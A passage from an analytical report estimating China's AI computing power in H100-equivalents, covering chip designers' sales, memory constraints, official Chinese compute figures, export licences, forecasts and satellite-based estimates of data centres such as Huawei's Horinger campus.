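The same division doesn't work for Hygon, because its revenue includes server processors and there is no sound way to separate them without a breakdown. Hygon's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 14.96 billion yuan, which at Cambricon's price would be 254,000 accelerators, three times IDC's count for all of 2025.

For companies that sell a mixture of large and small accelerators, dividing revenue by the price of computing power is safer. Cambricon's customers paid about 226,000 yuan per H100e in 2025. At that price, MetaX's expected revenue of 2.54 to 3.11 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026 is equivalent to 11,000 to 14,000 H100e, and Moore Threads' expected 2025 revenue of 1.52 billion yuan is equivalent to 6,700. These estimates do not depend on how many cards the computing power was divided into, but they could be too low if the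 smaller companies charge less than Cambricon.

T-Head publishes no separate accounts, but Alibaba disclosed with its earnings that T-Head had delivered 470,000 chips by February 2026, according to TrendForce's *Alibaba’s T-Head Reportedly Hits 470K Chip Shipments, Expands Amid Unclear IPO Timeline* (2026). The total had reached 560,000 by May, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*, so T-Head was delivering about 30,000 chips a month. At the time of the earlier figure, its revenue was running at more than 10 billion yuan a year, or about 28,000 yuan per chip at that delivery rate. That comes to 185,000 yuan per H100e, not far below Cambricon's price, so the shipment and revenue figures are at least consistent.

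T-Head's chips are also getting faster, which makes ChinaTalk's conversion less reliable. Its figure of 0.15 H100e per chip fits the Zhenwu 810E, which Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* describes as largely comparable to Nvidia's H20. T-Head says that its next chip, the M890, has three times the 810E's performance. If that is true of 8-bit arithmetic, an M890 is worth 0.45 H100e, and the 90,000 chips delivered between February and May add between 13,500 and 40,500 H100e, depending on how many are M890s.

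*T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (Wu, 2026) reports another threefold increase for the V900, announced in September, which would make it faster than an H100. T-Head said at the time that it had more than 650 business customers, but apparently gave no new total for chips.

Kunlunxin's chips may soon be easier to count. The company plans to list in Hong Kong, and its prospectus could include unit sales, as Iluvatar's disclosures did. TrendForce reports that customers other than Baidu, its parent company, provided more than half of Kunlunxin's revenue in 2025. This helps because Baidu's consolidated revenue excludes Kunlunxin's sales to Baidu. However, Kunlunxin asked prospective investors to commit to buying its chips, according to The Next Web's *Baidu’s chip unit Kunlunxin is targeting a $50 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Chips sold on those terms would exist but could sit unused for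 some time.

Updating only Cambricon, MetaX and T-Head raises ChinaTalk's total for the nine designers from 204,000 H100e to between 260,000 and 290,000. This is probably still too low, because it includes nothing from T-Head after May 2026 and no new sales by the other six. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, Broadcom would ship 290,000 H100e in about two weeks.

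The comparison is less reassuring for a limit on frontier training, because there are many chips from the nine companies and T-Head builds systems in which more than 1,000 V900s work together.

### Counting the same wafers and memory twice

Sales of finished chips by different companies can be added together without double counting. Double counting occurs when an estimator calculates how many chips SMIC's wafers or China's memory could support, attributes them all to Huawei, and then adds other designers' sales. Adding company targets together can also double count, because Huawei and Cambricon may each be planning to use the same capacity.

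One way to test for this is to compare the supply of memory with the amount the chips needed. The estimate of Huawei's foreign HBM assumed that Huawei received 80 per cent of 13 million stacks, which left 2.6 million for everyone else. At 16 GB each, those hold about 42 million GB. A Siyuan 590 has 80 GB and a Zhenwu 810E has 96 GB. If a fifth of packages failed, Cambricon's sales in 2024 and 2025 needed 13.5 million GB, and T-Head's 265,000 cards in 2025 would have needed another 32 million.

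Those two companies would have used more than the share left for Huawei's rivals, leaving none for Kunlunxin, Hygon or the start-ups. Some of T-Head's cards may have been older models with less memory, since it launched the 810E publicly only in January 2026. Huawei's rivals may also have bought memory not counted in the 13 million. If neither explains the excess, Huawei received less than 80 per cent and began 2026 with less old memory than that estimate allows.

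Cambricon's plan to make 300,000 chips in 2026 has the same problem. At 80 GB each, they would take 30 million GB of HBM, allowing for packaging losses. Under the assumptions behind the estimate of 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM, only about 8.5 million GB of that HBM would be left for other designers. That is enough for 85,000 Siyuan 590s if Cambricon got all of it. Cambricon's revenue suggests it had sold more than that by September, so it must have had other memory, perhaps from an old stock, or a larger share of Chinese production than the Huawei estimate allows.

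### Designs below the US thresholds

By ChinaTalk's conversions, the typical chip from each of the nine designers falls below 4,800 TPP, the main US threshold for data-centre chips in October 2023. The fastest, Cambricon's, is about 4,100. All nine are above 1,600, so whether US controls covered them depended on their die area. If the die was large enough, a foreign foundry could make the chip for an unlisted designer without a licence.

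Published specifications are too inconsistent to determine which chips qualified. For the Siyuan 590, Epoch AI lists a TPP of 4,493 from one source, but the 8-bit speed it uses gives 4,096 and a reported 16-bit speed gives 5,520. The last figure is above the main threshold and would make each chip worth 0.35 H100e instead of 0.26, which is a third more computing power from the same number of units.

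This matters mainly to the conversion for Cambricon, since SMIC makes the 590, but it could affect the count for companies that used TSMC. Both an estimate based on SMIC's wafers and BIS's licence files would miss those companies' chips. The US government restricted this route with its order to TSMC in November 2024 and the foundry rule of January 2025. It largely closed the route in November 2026, when it removed the transistor tests for Chinese designers. Iluvatar's packaging was interrupted between November 2024 and February 2025, and the company then moved to another supplier. The timing fits the order and the foundry rule, though Caixin Global does not attribute the interruption to them. Chips delivered before then are still in use, and no public figure separates them from those made in China.

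### Accelerators from Korea, Japan and Europe

Companies in Korea, Japan and Europe also design accelerators, but their volumes are too small to alter a world total. Most use the same foundries as the American designers. Of the two best-known Korean start-ups, Rebellions uses Samsung and FuriosaAI uses TSMC. TSMC has also made chips for Preferred Networks in Japan and for Graphcore, a British company that Japan's SoftBank bought in 2024.

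None of them appears to have published sales close to those of the larger Chinese designers. Epoch AI thinks that all the designers missing from its dataset together account for less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. This limit is loose, because 10 per cent would be about 2 million H100e, but it has to cover Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several American start-ups as well as most of the Chinese companies. Epoch AI admits that its research on individual companies was fairly shallow, and it relies partly on the argument that people would have heard of any other designer as large as AMD.

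Intel's experience strengthens that argument. It hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 accelerators in 2025, each with specifications roughly equal to an H100's, but by mid-year it had written off $361 million of Gaudi inventory. Intel struggled to sell that many even with its customers and money, so a start-up in Seoul or Bristol is unlikely to have sold as many without anyone noticing.

If Korean, Japanese and European designers had nevertheless sold 100,000 accelerators, each as fast as a Siyuan 590, those chips would amount to 26,000 H100e. That is 0.13 per cent of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates the designers in its dataset have sold. Even if every chip matched an H100, the share would be 0.5 per cent. An estimator can leave these chips out for now without making the total noticeably less accurate.

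US records might cover some of these chips better than they cover Nvidia's shipments from Taiwan to Ireland, because the foundries' quarterly reports to BIS should include chips made for authorised designers in Korea. But a later sale from Korea to a Japanese data centre would ordinarily leave no US record.

The Korean, Japanese and European governments could fill most of the gap in the count by asking their own companies for sales figures. That would be worth doing before a halt, even though the numbers are small, because 100,000 accelerators in one place could be enough for a frontier training run.

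## Adding the estimates up and testing the total

To get a national total, an estimator first converts every chip count into H100-equivalents, using the ratio of each chip's speed to the H100's. For the Ascend 910C, the result depends on which speed the estimator uses.

### Converting the 910C and the 950

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so it counts as 1,000 ÷ 1,979, or 0.51 H100e.

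The 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, the format behind the H100's rating, so Epoch AI compares the chips' 16-bit speeds. SemiAnalysis puts the 910C's at 780 trillion operations per second, which is 0.79 times the H100's 989 trillion. ChinaTalk's slightly lower figure of 0.77 comes from Epoch AI's sales dataset. Because no 8-bit integer rating is available for the 910C, Epoch AI assumes there that the chip handles 8-bit integers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

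Both methods count the same gain from 8-bit arithmetic for the 910C as for the H100. But a laboratory that trains in 8-bit floating point on H100s would have to use 16-bit arithmetic on 910Cs, so for that laboratory a 910C is worth only 780 ÷ 1,979, or 0.39 H100e.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 910Cs. At the standard ratios, the 950s equal 541,000 H100e and the 910Cs 339,000, which add up to Epoch AI's published total of 880,000 H100e.

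### Bandwidth, networks, software and broken chips

Chips can also be compared by how fast they read their memory, which is a better basis when they are generating text. An H100 reads its memory at 3.35 TB/s.

| Chip | Arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.51 | 1.19 |
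| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 |

Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's 2026 output is equal to about 1.15 million H100s. Epoch AI calculates this measure only for the Ascends that use Chinese HBM, which it puts at 0.3 million H100s, or 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's output. On the same scale, Huawei's total 2026 output would be between 5 and 6 per cent of Nvidia's, compared with less than 4 per cent by arithmetic performance.

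The Nvidia chips already in China make a bigger difference. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025. Together, those H20s have less than a third of the combined arithmetic speed of the Ascends in ChinaTalk's count, but almost twice their combined memory bandwidth. China is therefore better equipped to run models than one would expect from its H100e total.

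The unit also does not account for how well chips are connected. Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwells links each GPU to the others at 0.9 TB/s, but traffic leaving the rack drops to 0.1 TB/s per chip. Huawei's CloudMatrix gives each of its 384 chips 0.4 TB/s. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, connects 8,192 chips at a nominal 1 TB/s each. According to Epoch AI, that figure is the rate at which a chip can send data into a shared network, and traffic between distant chips may hit congestion. Huawei has not published measurements of any such congestion, so it is unclear whether correcting for networking would raise or lower the value of an Ascend.

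Software can matter more than any of this. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which one Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per GPU with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C performed 60 per cent as well as an H100, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Counting each 910C as 0.6 of an H100 instead of 0.77 would lower the total for ChinaTalk's 650,000 910Cs by about 109,000 H100e.

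ChinaTalk also doesn't subtract chips that have failed. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's GPUs probably last between three and six years, so the A100s and A800s that Chinese companies bought up to 2023 should fail first. If all of them had already failed, the total would drop by only about 100,000 H100e. McGuire describes Ascends as much less reliable than Nvidia's chips but gives no failure rate.

### The national ledger

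ChinaTalk's 2026 estimate is the fullest public account of the computing power available to China. It gives a median and a 90 per cent range for each source.

| Source | Median, H100e | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
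| Rented in data centres abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, about 1.82 million H100e were physically in China, and Chinese companies had designed about half of that, or 904,000. Epoch AI estimated at the time that the leading designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide, and the Chinese designs were equal to 4.5 per cent of that.

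The range for the total is wider than it needs to be. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high ones, which would be right only if all four estimates erred in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a range of roughly 2.2 million to 4.0 million. Smuggling and renting may even offset each other, since a company that can rent Blackwells in Malaysia has less reason to smuggle them.

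ChinaTalk attributes the range for Chinese chips mainly to uncertainty about how to convert them into H100e, especially Huawei's. Valuing the 910C at 0.39 H100e would alone cut the median from 904,000 to 661,000.

The rented chips are the hardest to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100e and says the true figure is probably near the bottom. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating over long distances. That objection seems weak. The chips in a training run need fast links to one another, but the customer can be on another continent.

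Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 180,000 H100e in 2024, 530,000 in 2025 and 880,000 in 2026. Adding the 260,000 to 290,000 from the nine other designers brings Chinese companies' total to nearly 1.9 million H100e by the end of 2026, about twice ChinaTalk's figure. If Chinese HBM does not arrive in volume this year, the total will be about 120,000 lower.

Yet the Chinese share of the world total has hardly changed. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to sell 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the earlier world stock of 20 million. If that stock covers chips sold up to about the end of 2025, the new total will be above 43 million, and Chinese designs will make up around 4 per cent.

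Chinese designs have probably grown as a share of the computing power in China. They would account for about 55 per cent of it even with Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e through 2025 and another 300,000 assumed for 2026.

### Working back from demand

A companion analysis by ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power China's AI services and laboratories use. The two writers worked separately and compared results only when both had finished. The demand estimate also came to 2.8 million H100e, in four steps:

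- Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously.
- If the chips that serve them are 55 per cent busy, China needs 431,000 H100e for this work.
- Training uses about 298 million H100-hours a year. If a training chip runs for four months a year at 80 per cent, it provides 2,336 hours, so training needs another 128,000 H100e.
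- These add up to about 558,000 H100e. Assuming that 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment gives 2.8 million.

The match depends on the 20 per cent figure, which the writer took from conversations and from ranges others had proposed. At 10 per cent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 per cent it would be 1.9 million.

The last step also seems to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes both spare inference capacity and training chips that stand idle for eight months of the year. On average, 237,000 chips are in use for services and about 34,000 for training. Dividing their total of 271,000 by 20 per cent gives 1.4 million H100e, half of ChinaTalk's answer.

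The demand estimate supports a floor of several hundred thousand H100e if the workload assumptions behind it are roughly right, but it cannot confirm 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's projections for the end of 2026 are similarly imprecise, ranging from 5 million to 22 million H100e depending on how fast the use of AI services grows.

### The Chinese government's own figure

The National Data Administration's *Digital China Development Report* puts China's national total for "intelligent computing" at 1,590 EFLOPS (billions of billions of operations a second) at the end of 2025. 高 (2026) notes in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* that the report specifies 16-bit arithmetic. Dividing the total by the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations a second gives 1.61 million H100e.

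The official total should be comparable with the 1.82 million H100e that ChinaTalk places inside China, and it is only 11 per cent lower. Some difference is expected, because chips in warehouses are not yet in any computing facility and owners of smuggled GPUs have a motive to leave them out. But ChinaTalk's estimates for legal imports and Chinese chips add up to only 1.36 million, so the official total includes either some smuggled GPUs or chips that ChinaTalk left out or undercounted.

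The officials' total is precise, but it is less clear how they arrived at it. Nvidia advertises a second speed for the H100, twice as high, which applies only when the chip can skip half of the numbers in a calculation. If data centres reported that speed, the official figure would be equivalent to closer to 800,000 H100e. Agencies also gave different totals for the end of June 2026. Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes the director of the National Institute of Data Development as giving 2,400 EFLOPS, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gave 2,185, a difference of 217,000 H100e.

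A series of official figures allows a better test because it shows how much computing power China added. Gu (2025) reports the ministry's figure for June 2025 in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*. Later figures appear in CGTN (2026), in TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) and, most recently, in 周 and 赵 (2026), *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*. The conversions below assume 16-bit arithmetic.

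| End of month | EFLOPS | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,880 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

The increase in the second half of 2025 looks too large. China would have added 811,000 H100e in six months, while smuggling and Huawei's output together came to about 842,000 for the whole year. Data centres may have been installing chips that had arrived earlier, or the ministry may have begun counting more facilities.

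For 2026, the estimates fit the official total well. The official total rose by about 1.01 million H100e in the first nine months. Three-quarters of Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for Huawei is 660,000. Smuggling at ChinaTalk's rate for 2025 would add 234,000, and the known sales of Cambricon, MetaX and T-Head would add between 70,000 and 100,000. The sum is slightly less than 1 million, or about 870,000 if no Ascend 950DTs shipped before October.

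This check is the most useful because the official series measures installed capacity, while the supply estimates are built from data on factories, memory and company accounts. The result would be hard to reconcile with Huawei making only 200,000 chips a year. Two errors could still cancel out, for example if Huawei made fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates and smugglers brought in more.

### The H200s that China did not receive

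Forecasts of China's legal chip imports for 2026 were badly wrong, even though these should be the easiest part of the total to predict because both governments have to approve them. The United States began considering licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case in January. One forecast from early in the year put H200s at about 60 per cent of the computing power China would acquire in 2026, and Ascends at about 25 per cent. The forecast was measured in Nvidia B300s. At 2.5 H100e per B300, it amounted to about 480,000 H200s and 200,000 H100e of Ascends.

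The first H200s did not arrive until August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each approved company could have up to 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October, and then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said there were no current plans for more and did not explain why.

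Epoch AI puts the average price of an H100 or H200 in 2025 at between $22,000 and $30,000. At those prices, $2.4 billion buys between 80,000 and 109,000 chips. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so this is also the number of H100e. Some of the chips may be outside the mainland. Huawei's output for the year was about nine times as large.

The forecast was too high for H200s and too low for Ascends. Like SemiAnalysis's forecast, it did not allow for the 950PR. The errors also show how much such a total depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing. McGuire considered a case in which Nvidia exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026, which would have more than doubled ChinaTalk's total within a year.

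### Why forecasts of Chinese supply differ

Most analysts who compare Huawei with Nvidia expect Huawei to fall further behind. The table compares Epoch AI's forecasts with the most generous case in McGuire's December 2025 analysis.

| Forecast | Year | Huawei's output | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 2026 | 880,000 H100e | Under 4% |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million chips | 4% |
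| McGuire, high case | 2027 | 4 million chips | 2% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2028 | Just under 1 million H100e | About 1% |
| Epoch AI, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | 2028 | 11 million H100e | 11% |
| Epoch AI, optimistic case for Chinese HBM | 2030 | 12 to 18 million H100e | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

McGuire's central estimate of Huawei's 2025 output was 400,000 chips, half of Epoch AI's later estimate. The high estimate, which McGuire called very aggressive, matched Epoch AI's. The conclusion about Nvidia still holds, because Nvidia's output is so much larger that doubling Huawei's adds only a few percentage points.

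Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, took the opposite view. In a podcast interview quoted in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, he argued that China already had enough computing power to build frontier AI. AI work can be divided among many processors, he said, so China could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. Huang had a commercial interest in the argument, having lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200 in China.

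This claim fails if it means matching Nvidia's total output. About 45 million Ascend 950s would be needed to equal what Nvidia is expected to sell in 2026. To make that many, SMIC would need about 190,000 wafers a month, assuming the illustrative 35 per cent die yield and an 80 per cent packaging yield. That is three times what SemiAnalysis forecasts for all of SMIC's advanced lines in 2026.

The claim is much stronger when applied to one training run. In 4-bit arithmetic, where Nvidia's advantage is greatest, a B300 is 6.75 times as fast as an Ascend 950. A cluster of 100,000 B300s would equal 675,000 Ascends on paper, fewer than Huawei is making this year. Most of this year's Ascends have slow memory, and no one has shown that so many can work together efficiently. But Nvidia's lead in annual output offers little reassurance to a government worried about a single undeclared run.

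People who expect rapid growth usually start from logic die production. Patel and colleagues calculate that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if its advanced lines made nothing else. Epoch AI's forecast could be consistent with both that figure and the higher yields Morgan Stanley expects, because it assumes that HBM will remain the limit on production through 2028.

Epoch AI breaks the gap in total computing power between Nvidia and an Ascend line that relies on Chinese HBM into two factors. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028, Nvidia's memory advantage falls to 11 times as CXMT expands, but its newer chips get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total is still about 100 times as large. To catch up, Huawei would therefore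 need China to solve its memory problem and its own chips to improve much faster than its published plans suggest.

The weakest part of the forecast for 2028 is that it counts only chips with HBM. In 2026, Ascend 950PRs without HBM provide about three times as much computing power as the 950DTs with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI leaves such chips out of its later figures because Huawei's plans through 2029 do not include more of them, though it accepts that plans can change. If Huawei built another 750,000 chips without HBM in 2028, at the speed expected of the Ascend 960 (about one H100e each), its output would rise by three-quarters but still be less than 2 per cent of Nvidia's.

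The optimistic case for 2030 assumes that China starts 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that each generation of Ascend is twice as fast as the one before. Epoch AI says this calculation is far rougher than its others.

China's industry ministry has a much lower target of 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030, according to TechNode, equal to about 9.9 million H100e at 16-bit precision. That is less than Huawei alone would make in one year in Epoch AI's optimistic case. To reach the target, capacity would have to grow by about 37 per cent a year from September 2026, after growing by 146 per cent in the previous twelve months. The ministry may have set a cautious target, but nothing about it suggests that the ministry is counting on the optimistic case.

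## Finding where the uncounted chips are installed

A production estimate gives the number of chips but not their locations, and anyone enforcing a limit on training would need both. Accelerators are easy to hide in storage, but running them in secret is hard because almost all the electricity they use turns into heat that has to leave the building. The cooling equipment for tens of thousands of chips usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it.

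Analysts usually start from a lead rather than search a whole country for data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most leads for its public directory of AI data centres come from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. Epoch AI then looks for the site in free, low-resolution images from the Sentinel-2 satellite, in which newly cleared land stands out, and buys detailed images once it has the location. These cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so watching a known site is cheap.

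An AI data centre has large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation, which in China is often indoors. A hall of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

Documents can help show where data centers are and which chips they contain, but many describe plans. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes sites, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, that local authorities had approved for construction even though US rules restricted shipments of the chips. Such an approval is a good guide to where a building will be, but a poor guide to which chips its owner eventually installs.

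Company statements also need checking. According to Gizmochina (2025), Huawei described a cluster of 432 CloudMatrix systems with 160,000 cards that had operated for more than two years. The card count roughly matches the number of systems, since 432 systems of 384 chips contain about 166,000 chips. But Huawei began shipping the 910C, the chip in these systems, in large numbers only in 2025, so those chips cannot have been running for two years. The 160,000 figure may be the size of the largest cluster that the design allows.

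### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI usually estimates a site's IT power, the electricity available to its computing hardware, from the cooling equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimated each unit's cooling capacity with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of the fans.

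At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry counts one "ton" of cooling, or 4,396 watts, for every three gallons a minute, so that flow corresponds to 212 MW.

Most checks are less accurate than that. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's results ranged from 77 to 118 per cent of it, though Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same data. It expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for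 a building of that size.

Heim and fellow researcher Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that power consumption and the type and number of chips are difficult to work out from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that no satellite image can show a GPU but considers the images good enough for broad estimates of capacity. The Omaha check supports the Federation's view on power, but working out the chips from the power requires evidence beyond the images.

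### Huawei's campus at Horinger

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used this method for Epoch AI on a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the North zone, one roof had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and another had no visible cooling equipment. Roofs in the South zone had many more towers and chillers. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone, with so little cooling, was unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. That left four finished buildings, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

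They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving fan leaves coloured "ghosts". Images of several fans at Horinger showed these ghosts. Another image appeared to show water vapour condensing above a cooling tower. According to a copy of Epoch AI's data published by Globaia (2026), snow had settled in the fan openings of some chillers at an Alibaba data centre in Zhangbei. This suggests the chillers were off, because warm air would have melted the snow.

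Moving fans show that a building is in use but not how full it is. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in the directory, therefore multiplies each building's capacity by 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. The four buildings have a combined capacity of 286 MW, so this method gives 217 MW, close to the 216 MW that Epoch AI expects when the last one opens. But the district average may not apply to Huawei's buildings. If they are full, the site has about a third more chips than Epoch AI estimates.

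Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network equipment. It infers the chip model from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. By this reasoning, the first building has mostly 910Cs and some 910Bs, and the others have only 910Cs. The three buildings now running would contain about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. At 170 MW, that is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

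| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | 4 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (forecast) | 5 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The first three dates come from satellite images, so each building may have opened earlier. The building that nearly doubled the total in August still needed some outside work on 12 May and could have opened at any time in the next three months. Epoch AI dates the fourth from a local government notice that a "completion acceptance filing" took place around 23 September, and allows three months for installing the servers. The fifth can reportedly hold 100,000 Ascend 950s. At the same 76 per cent occupancy, it would add about 38,000 H100e.

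Cottier and Bye give a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e for the present total. If nearly all the chips are 910Cs, that is about 47,000 to 183,000 chips. Even the low end meets Epoch AI's standard for a frontier training run, which is tens of thousands of accelerators. But the range is too wide to be used to detect the removal of 20,000 chips.

The study put Horinger at 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100e, which lowers Horinger's figure to 5.5 per cent. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW in early November, compared with 1,246 MW now, an increase larger than Horinger's entire capacity.

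### How many Ascends have a known address

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026. With a four-month delay between sale and installation, owners could have installed roughly that many by August. The 113,000 chips at Horinger would be 7.5 per cent of the total and about 9 per cent of its computing power, leaving nearly 1.4 million chips somewhere else.

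Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One is in Wuhu, in the eastern province of Anhui. Chang and Li's *China turns farmland into AI powerhouse to rival Stargate* describes a computing hub there that Huawei runs with China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile. ServerNews' *Huawei представила четырёхуровневый 3D-ЦОД в качестве эталона для ИИ-кластеров* (2026) reports that Huawei designed its four-level data centre in Wuhu to hold clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators. That figure is the data centre's capacity and doesn't show how many chips are installed.

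The other is a campus at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, run by the data centre company VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates the campus has 123,000 H100e and 221 MW of IT power, which implies about 160,000 910Cs. If Wuhu has as many Ascends as Horinger, the three sites together have about 386,000, or a quarter of those Huawei had sold by March.

The VNET estimate is weaker than the one for Horinger. Epoch AI dates the opening of each building by adding three months to its structural completion, and does not mention adjusting for empty racks. At 76 per cent occupancy, the campus would have 93,000 H100e. Epoch AI also infers that the chips are 910Cs, and calls its identification of ByteDance as the owner speculative. By its own estimates, 160,000 is about a quarter of all the 910Cs Huawei had made by the end of 2025, a large share for one campus.

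The chip model matters more than the occupancy. The next table shows what 221 MW could support if the halls contained Nvidia chips instead, based on power figures from other sites in Globaia's copy of the data.

| If every chip were | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 279,000 | 42,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 160,000 | 123,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 101,000 | 254,000 |

All three could look the same from above. If VNET's campus has no Ascends, the share of Ascends with a known address falls from a quarter to about 15 per cent.

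Horinger is also a poor test of the production estimates. Epoch AI infers the number of chips there from electricity and the chip model from its sales data, so if Huawei had sold half as many 910Cs, the estimate for Horinger might hardly change. The sites found would contradict the production estimates only if together they needed more chips than Huawei is estimated to have made.

Epoch AI estimates that its directory covered 46 per cent of the world's installed AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. An older Epoch AI dataset of computing clusters covered 10 to 20 per cent in March 2025. But most of the 99 sites in the new directory are in the United States, so its coverage of China is probably lower than the worldwide figure. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* suggests other places to look, such as Qingyang in Gansu province,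 where Huawei and the three big telecom companies have planned data centres.

### Announced sites that may be mostly empty

Some announced sites are far larger than Horinger. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese AI company Z.ai has a 1 GW data centre built entirely on Chinese chips, at an undisclosed location. At Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, filling it would take about 660,000 910Cs, equal to most of the 812,000 AI chips that Huawei shipped in 2025. Tom's Hardware adds that China can build the shell of a 1 GW data centre much faster than it can produce the chips to fill it. A site's power capacity therefore limits how many chips it could run, but the site may hold fewer.

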